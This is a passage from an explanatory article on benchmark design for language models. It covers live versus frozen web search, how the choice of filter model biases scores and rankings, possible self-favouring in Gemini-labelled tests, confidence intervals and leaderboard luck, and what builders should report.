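GPT-5 and o3 lead with either tool, but with the better one Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from third to last of the six and Claude Sonnet 4 rises from last to third. On a leaderboard that used only one of the tools, the order would appear to reflect the models alone. Live search services may well have similar effects, since they returned supporting evidence to Selvam and Ghosh's agent at very different rates. But Selvam and Ghosh tested only one model, so their results can't show a change in ranking.

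### Choosing between live and frozen search

The lightest remedy keeps live search but blocks sites known to host the answers. This makes the test only slightly less realistic, since ordinary users rarely need those sites. But a blocklist will miss new copies, so Han and colleagues recommend also searching the agents' logs for the exact test questions. A stricter remedy is to allow only pages from before the benchmark's release. In their experiments, this lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that later pages had been helping. However, it relies on correct page dates, and it would ruin a test like SealQA, where finding recent information is part of the task.

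Keeping the questions private protects them better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* publishes half of its factual-recall questions, keeps the other half private and has Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, run every evaluation. Comparing a model's scores on the two halves can reveal whether it has memorised the public questions, but not whether it was trained on other questions made with the same recipe, which would raise both scores. Outsiders can't check the answer keys of private questions, and audits by outsiders found many of the errors in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. Private questions also don't stay fully secret, because testing a proprietary model means sending them to its developer's servers, and a search agent may pass parts of them to a search company.

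Giving every model the same search service, as FACTS Search does with Brave, makes the comparison fairer. It is also less realistic, because people use each model with its own search tool, and the tool can affect the score. GPT-4.1, for example, did better on SealQA with ChatGPT's search than with pasted Google results. Even with a single service, search results change over time, so a model tested in December searches a different web from one tested in June.

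Only a frozen collection of documents, such as the one in *BrowseComp-Plus*, prevents changes on the web from affecting scores, and this makes small differences easier to interpret. *CAFE* (2026), for example, reports that a training method raised a small model's accuracy on *BrowseComp-Plus* from 4.4% to 7.7%. On the live web, a gain that small could come from a change in the search results. Researchers can also vary the search method while keeping the documents the same, as in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), where agents explore the pages with command-line tools instead of a search engine.

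The frozen version is less realistic partly because of which questions were kept. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions but no list of supporting pages, so OpenAI's o3 was given each question with its answer and searched for pages that proved every part of it. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and filling gaps. Questions were removed if o3 found no evidence, a program couldn't download a page, or the students couldn't complete the proof, which left 830. This probably removed some of the questions whose evidence is hardest to find, which are the kind BrowseComp was designed to collect. The remaining questions are answerable, since GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when given all the evidence, compared with 35.4% when it had to search with the better tool.

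The collection is also tiny compared with the web, at about 100,000 documents. To check whether this mattered, the researchers added general web pages to bring it to 9.8 million documents. The better search tool kept its lead, and they concluded that the original size was sufficient. But for Qwen3-32B, one of the two weak models they tested, the lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The ranking of the search tools therefore seems more trustworthy than the size of the gap between them, and the strongest agents might respond differently.

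A benchmark can still age after its pages are frozen. Models can train on the published questions, and a model that knows about recent events may give a newer answer than the saved pages support. Stating a date in the question solves the second problem. Frozen search is generally better for comparing models or tracking progress, while measuring what users will experience requires live search, repeated at intervals. Running both on the same questions would show how much the choice matters.

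With live search, someone also has to review and update the answer keys regularly, as Pham and colleagues promised to do for SealQA. Updating the keys doesn't make the benchmark less realistic, but it takes continuing work and makes scores from different versions hard to compare. If a key contained an error, every saved answer should be rescored after the correction. But if the key changed because the world did, last year's answers should still be marked against last year's key, so the builder has to keep the old keys and record the date of every run.

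## Comparing models fairly and reporting the score

A filtered benchmark can rank models unfairly even if its answer keys are sound and it has no artefacts, because some of the models on its leaderboard may have been used to choose the questions. Its scores are also easy to misread, because its mix of questions differs from what people ask outside the test.

### The 2021 study of eighteen filter models

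In 2021 Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of filter model matters by running AFLite with each of 18 language models, which had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each model supplied the embeddings that AFLite used to remove predictable items from four existing datasets. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, consist of multiple-choice questions about common sense. The team then trained the same 18 models separately and tested each on every filtered set, averaging over three training runs and three filtering runs.

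Filtering made the tests harder for models in general, and stronger filter models usually lowered scores further. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI questions. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. Scores fell less on the common-sense questions, where most models stayed far above chance.

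Strong filters scrambled the ranking of the models on MNLI and SNLI. On the common-sense questions, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on which model did the filtering.

Models did especially badly on questions filtered with a version of the same pretrained model. Nearly all of them fell several places in the rankings, and none rose on any dataset. Luck would cause some falls, since a first-place model can only go down, but it would also have moved some middling models up. The lack of any rise is therefore good evidence of a real penalty.

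Phang and colleagues also examined how often people agreed on the answers. Five crowd workers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the datasets' builders had accepted an item if at least three of the five agreed. The items that AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement whichever model did the filtering. Agreement was lower on the remaining items and fell almost steadily as the filter models got stronger. Those items may be ambiguous, mislabelled, or hard enough that careful people make mistakes, but the researchers could not tell which. Scoring by the majority label hides this disagreement. If three people chose one label and two chose another, a model that chooses the second label gets no credit. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for such items and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide.

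The study's smaller experiments used two datasets of questions that people wrote to fool a model. On Adversarial NLI, about half of the tested models scored at chance in the first round, and most did in the second and third, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, which the writers were trying to fool in those later rounds, scored well below chance. AdversarialQA consists of reading comprehension questions, each written to fool one of three models. Scores generally fell as the targeted model got stronger, both for that model and for the others. Only two of the models used in writing these datasets were among the 18, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about how large the penalty is when people write the questions.

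Rankings on adversarially filtered questions also call for caution. A harder test pushes all the models' scores towards chance, and luck affects the order more when scores are close together. Suppose that 1,000 questions survive filtering and that two models' true accuracies on them are 38% and 40%. The worse model will score higher about 18% of the time. If the same two models' true accuracies were 80% and 88% on 1,000 unfiltered questions, this would almost never happen. An unstable ranking is therefore partly a result of the test being very hard, and doesn't by itself show that the filter was biased against any model. Difficulty less easily explains why models score worse when they share a base model with the one used for filtering.

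### Filter bias in current models

The models in that study were small by today's standards, and each was trained for a particular task. Filters now mostly use answers from general-purpose models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the penalty still exists but can be slight when the filter is mild.

The most useful of them is in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One of its two tests started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, which a model had drafted from community-written articles. Seven open-weight models answered them, and the builders kept the 1,696 questions that at least one model got wrong. They then repeated the selection with one model left out and scored that model on the resulting set. The table compares each model's two scores. The last column is calculated from the sizes of the two sets.

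| Model | Score when it helped to filter (%) | Score when left out (%) | Questions that only it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 74.6 | 75.4 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.0 | 61.3 | 63 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 54.3 | 56.1 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.1 | 56.3 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.8 | 54.2 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.9 | 52.9 | 191 |

Every model scored lower, by 0.8 to 6.0 points, when it was included in the filter. Including a model adds the questions that it alone missed, and these all count against its score. Llama's score fell the most because it had the most such questions. The ranking stayed the same except that Nemotron and Gemma 3, which are nearly tied, swapped places.

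Huang and colleagues describe the bias as near zero for models of middling ability, because those models, when left out of the filtering, scored within about 3 points of the average for the six that took part. That comparison mixes bias with differences in ability. Comparing each model's score when it takes part in the filtering with its score when it doesn't is more sensitive, and shows a small penalty for all six. The penalty is small because the rule was mild and kept 64% of the pool. Under a rule like Seal-0's, which keeps only the questions that every filter model fails, each of the six would have scored zero.

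Filtering questions with one model may also lower the scores of other models that answer like it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* removed judicial exam questions whose answers Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess from the options alone. The study then measured how often 12 other models picked the same option as Haiku on the remaining questions, and how much lower they scored on those than on a sample of 200 rejected ones. Agreement with Haiku was strongly correlated with the drop in score (0.89), but much of that correlation came from one model that answered A to almost everything. Without that model the correlation was 0.58, which could still be due to chance with only 11 models. Of those 11, GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku least often and had the smallest drop in score.

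Several other studies found that filtering left the ranking nearly intact. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, cut 23,250 items to 7,262 by removing those that models could answer without really using the picture and those that had become too easy. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the full and filtered sets was 0.98, and 21 models moved by at most one place. The gap between the top five and the bottom five models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) likewise found that hard texts gathered from the web reproduced the ranking of models on the whole collection more closely than a random selection did.

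*FinResearchBench II* (2026) grades financial reports against lists of criteria, and it filters the criteria rather than the questions. To test the filter on models that had no part in it, its builders repeated the selection with each of the 120 possible groups of seven from their ten systems, then ranked all ten each time. The correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.978 and never fell below 0.891. The choice of systems therefore made little difference to the ranking, but every ranking used filtered criteria, so the test doesn't measure how filtering itself affected the results.

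These results differ from the scrambled rankings of 2021 because the filters did different things. Removing questions that every model answers correctly can't change the order of the models, and it makes the differences between them easier to see. A harsher filter also removes questions that separate good models from bad ones, until most of the remaining questions are too hard for every model or have a doubtful answer key. Luck and the filter model's particular weaknesses then affect the ranking much more.

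A filter can also fail to make a test much harder. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot errors in medical reasoning. Its builders chose a hard subset of 700 items from 6,500, partly by requiring that GPT-4o mini had failed the underlying medical question in all eight attempts. On average, nine leading models scored only 1.5 points lower on this subset, and one of them did no worse. Answering a medical question is a different task from finding errors in reasoning, so GPT-4o mini's wrong answers were a poor guide to how much other models would struggle to find errors.

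### Keeping filter models off the leaderboard

Phang and colleagues suggested combining several different filter models, which should make the questions depend less on any one model's weaknesses. They didn't test this, and warned that it wouldn't improve the low agreement among annotators that they had found with every filter model. Combining models also mostly spreads the penalty across the filter models instead of removing it, since all five of Seal-0's filter models start from zero.

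A builder can avoid this by ranking only models that had no part in the filtering. Google did this for FACTS Parametric by filtering with open-weight models and ranking proprietary ones. This removes the direct penalty, but the filter models may still be related to the ranked ones. Google makes both the open-weight Gemma models and Gemini, and OpenAI makes both gpt-oss and GPT-5. Open-weight filter models are therefore safest when they come from developers with no models on the leaderboard.

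When the overlap is unavoidable, a builder can still test for bias. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for *JMedEthicBench*, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They gave 3,350 candidate requests to five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused. Because refusing is the right response, any bias should favour the filter models' families, the opposite of the usual direction.

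The team compared 15 models from those five families with three models from other families: Grok 4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. The scores run from 1 (harmful) to 10 (safe).

| Family | Models tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Families outside the filter | 3 | 6.17 |

Three of the five filter families scored about the same as the outside models or lower, and a test that treated each model as one observation found no significant difference (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that the high scores of the Claude and GPT models reflect real differences in safety. That is plausible, but with just three outside models, the test could have detected only a very large bias. They also estimate that the filter families' advantage is between 0.03 and 2.11 points.

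Their other check on the filter is even weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only exact model that both helped filter and was ranked. It scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36, but Opus is the more capable model and might have led by more if Sonnet had not helped filter.

A gap between model families can come from ability as easily as from bias, and the discarded requests could help separate the two. If the filter gave the Claude models an advantage, their lead over models from other families should be larger on requests that passed the filter than on a random sample of those that failed it. Someone would first have to check that the discarded requests did deserve a refusal.

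Liu and colleagues did use this kind of comparison for a separate question, whether models do better on conversations written by models from their own family. They took 300 conversations from a model's own family and 300 from others, and adjusted for each model's general safety and each conversation's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that Claude had written.

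### Whether Gemini's labels favour Gemini

FACTS Parametric excludes its filter models from the leaderboard but includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the silver labels and grades the responses. This could favour Gemini models.

First, wrong labels could favor Gemini models. If Gemini's answer is wrong and the human checkers miss it, another Gemini model is more likely than a rival to repeat the mistake and be marked right. Second, the choice of questions could favor them even if every key were correct. A question entered the benchmark only if Gemini could find an answer to it with a supporting Wikipedia page, so facts that Gemini tends to get wrong are probably under-represented. Third, grading could favor them if the judge grades answers phrased like its own more leniently.

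Models that write or grade tests may favour themselves or their own family, but the evidence is mixed. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), which mainly studies translation, found that Gemini, GPT and Claude each favoured their own translations when grading, even though people had written the original texts. *Silencer* (2025) found a similar bias in models that write test questions and traced it to several causes. But when *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had models from four families generate tests, the generator's family had practically no advantage, and no family came first on its own test. Zheng and colleagues found measurable but usually modest family effects. Grading a short factual answer against a key also leaves much less room for a grader's preferences than grading a translation.

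*The FACTS Leaderboard* checked its grading by comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro as the sole judge with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4. Both ranked the tested models in the same order, which makes a serious grading bias unlikely. The comparison doesn't test the labels or the choice of questions, because both judges used the same answer keys.

These are some of the scores, with FACTS Search for comparison:

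| Model | FACTS Parametric (%) | FACTS Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than Grok 4, o3 and GPT-5 on Parametric, where Gemini supplied the labels, and well below them on Search, where the builders removed questions that Gemini models had answered correctly. These two choices may have caused the pattern, but it could also arise because Gemini 2.5 Pro remembers facts well and searches badly. The scores fit both explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's low score on Parametric doesn't rule out an advantage for Gemini models there, since a smaller model may know fewer facts.

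The scores limit how much of a lead wrong labels could explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Grok 4 by 4.6 points, or about 97 of the 2,104 questions. A wrong label that Gemini matches can move the gap by two questions, because Gemini gains a mark and Grok loses one if it gave the true answer. For label errors alone to account for the lead, the human checkers must have missed at least 49 of them. That error rate of 2.3% is quite possible, since 2.8% of the SimpleQA questions that a third person answered had real problems. Gemini 3 Pro leads Grok 4 by about 375 questions, which would take at least 188 such labels, or 9%, so label errors are unlikely to explain all of that lead. The scores don't limit how much the choice of questions could explain, because nobody knows which questions Gemini's labelling left out. To measure that effect, a builder could have people or another developer's model label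 a random part of the original pool, filter it in the same way, and see whether Gemini's lead shrinks.

### How precise a score is

Strict filters leave few questions, so their scores are imprecise. GPT-5 scored 43.2% on Seal-0, which is 48 of 111 questions. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.432 and n = 111, the square root is 0.047, so the margin is about 9 points either way and the interval runs from 34% to 52%. A margin of 3 points would require about 1,050 questions. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions, and its margins are about 2 points.

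The interval accounts for chance in which questions were included, but not for wrong answer keys, changing search results or differences in how people run the test, which can matter more. On an exam benchmark by Huang and colleagues, Mistral Large scored 58.2% and came last because it followed the example in the prompt and labeled its answers in a style that used a Chinese character, which the scoring program couldn't read. With the example removed, it scored 83.9% and came first.

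Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, because both answered the same questions. A better comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose one model gets 48 of 111 right and another gets 57. If the second model alone got 12 questions right and the first alone got 3, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time between equally good models. If the split was 30 to 21, the difference would still be nine questions, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. If the builder publishes each model's result on each question, anyone can make this comparison.

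The top score on a leaderboard is also likely to be too high, because the first-place model often had good luck as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this inflation by drawing thousands of smaller random samples of a benchmark's tasks. For each sample, they find the winner and measure how far its score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale the average excess to the full number of tasks. When they chose a winner on half of the tasks and checked its score on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

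Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was inflated by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a range of plausible ranks for each model and grouping models whose ranges overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, this puts 13 of 173 models in the leading group.

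The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it requires four times as many. If a similar field of models competed on 111 questions instead of 500, the 0.9 points would become about 1.9. A strict filter makes record scores harder to achieve, but it also makes them less reliable because it leaves fewer questions.

### From the survivors back to the whole pool

A control sample lets a builder estimate how a model would have done without the filter:

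Pool accuracy = s × (accuracy on survivors) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on rejected items)

Here s is the share of the pool that survived filtering. Suppose 500 of 10,000 items survived, so s is 0.05, and a model correctly answers 40% of those and 92% of a random sample of rejected items. Its estimated accuracy on the whole pool is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 92 = 2.0 + 87.4 = 89.4%.

The model fails on 10.6% of this pool, so its 40% score doesn't imply a 60% failure rate in ordinary use. Most of its failures on the pool are on items that the filter rejected. These make up 95% of the pool and, at an 8% failure rate, contribute 7.6 of the 10.6 points. Even the 10.6% applies to ordinary use only if the pool resembles what people ask. The FACTS Parametric pool, for example, came from users' interests, but the builders deliberately favoured its less common topics.

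The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the control sample of rejected items. With 200 of them, the margin on the 92% is about 3.8 points, which adds 3.6 points to the margin for the whole pool. The 500 survivors add only 0.2 points. Testing more rejected items would therefore improve the precision of the pool estimate much more than testing more survivors.

Huang and colleagues scored a newer model, Qwen3.8 27B, on their entire pool, so their results illustrate the formula with real data. The model, which had no part in the filtering, correctly answered 72.0% of all 2,665 questions and 59.0% of the 1,696 that survived filtering. It must therefore have answered about 95% of the 969 rejected questions correctly. A builder who had tested only a random sample of the rejected questions would have measured a score close to 95% on them and recovered the 72% for the whole pool.

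This weighting also makes comparisons with the filter models fairer. A filter model does unusually badly on the survivors and correspondingly well on the rejected items, and these effects cancel when the builder combines the two groups' scores in the right proportions. The builder can calculate this total from the attempts made during filtering, as long as both groups' scores come from those attempts. Combining filtering attempts on the survivors with fresh attempts on the control sample would understate the filter model's accuracy.

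*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* gives a tentative example of this. With the questions visible, Claude Haiku 4.5, the filter model, scored 57.5% on the survivors, about the same as Amazon's Nova Pro at 58.0%. On the rejected items, Haiku scored 80.5% and Nova Pro 73.9%. Since 67.8% of the pool survived, the weighted estimates for the whole pool are 64.9% for Haiku and 63.1% for Nova Pro, which puts Haiku ahead. Both leads are within the margin of error, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't establish which model is better.

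### What to publish

Readers can correct for most of these problems if the builder reports how the filter worked. The right-hand column gives sample entries for an invented benchmark, based on the numbers above.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Size and source of the candidate pool | 10,000 questions generated from encyclopaedia articles |
| Filter models, with versions and dates | Four named open-weight models, run 1–5 June 2026 |
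| Attempts and rule | Four attempts per model, without search; kept if all 16 failed |
| Share kept | 500 questions (5%) |
| Estimated errors in the keys | 12 wrong in a random 200 survivors (6%, interval 3–10%) |
| Score on survivors | 40%, margin 4 points |
| Score on the control sample | 92% of 200 rejected items, margin 4 points |
| Estimated score on the whole pool | 89%, margin 4 points |
| Scores of filter models | Listed separately and marked as filter models |

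The estimate of answer-key errors should describe the keys as published. If people corrected the questions that survived filtering, someone needs to audit a fresh sample afterwards. Reports should mark the scores of models that wrote questions or supplied labels, as well as those of the filter models. Huang and colleagues mark the score of gpt-oss-120b, which drafted their questions and helped filter them.

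Dates matter because claims about difficulty go out of date quickly. Huang and colleagues fixed their filter models on 24 August 2026, when those models scored between 47% and 75% on the questions that passed the filter. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above 75%, and the best scored 91.6%. The questions still separated models well, but the claim that they were hard for current models had become a claim about the models available in August. Huang and colleagues also published each filter model's result on every question, so anyone can select a harder set from the same pool without generating a new pool.
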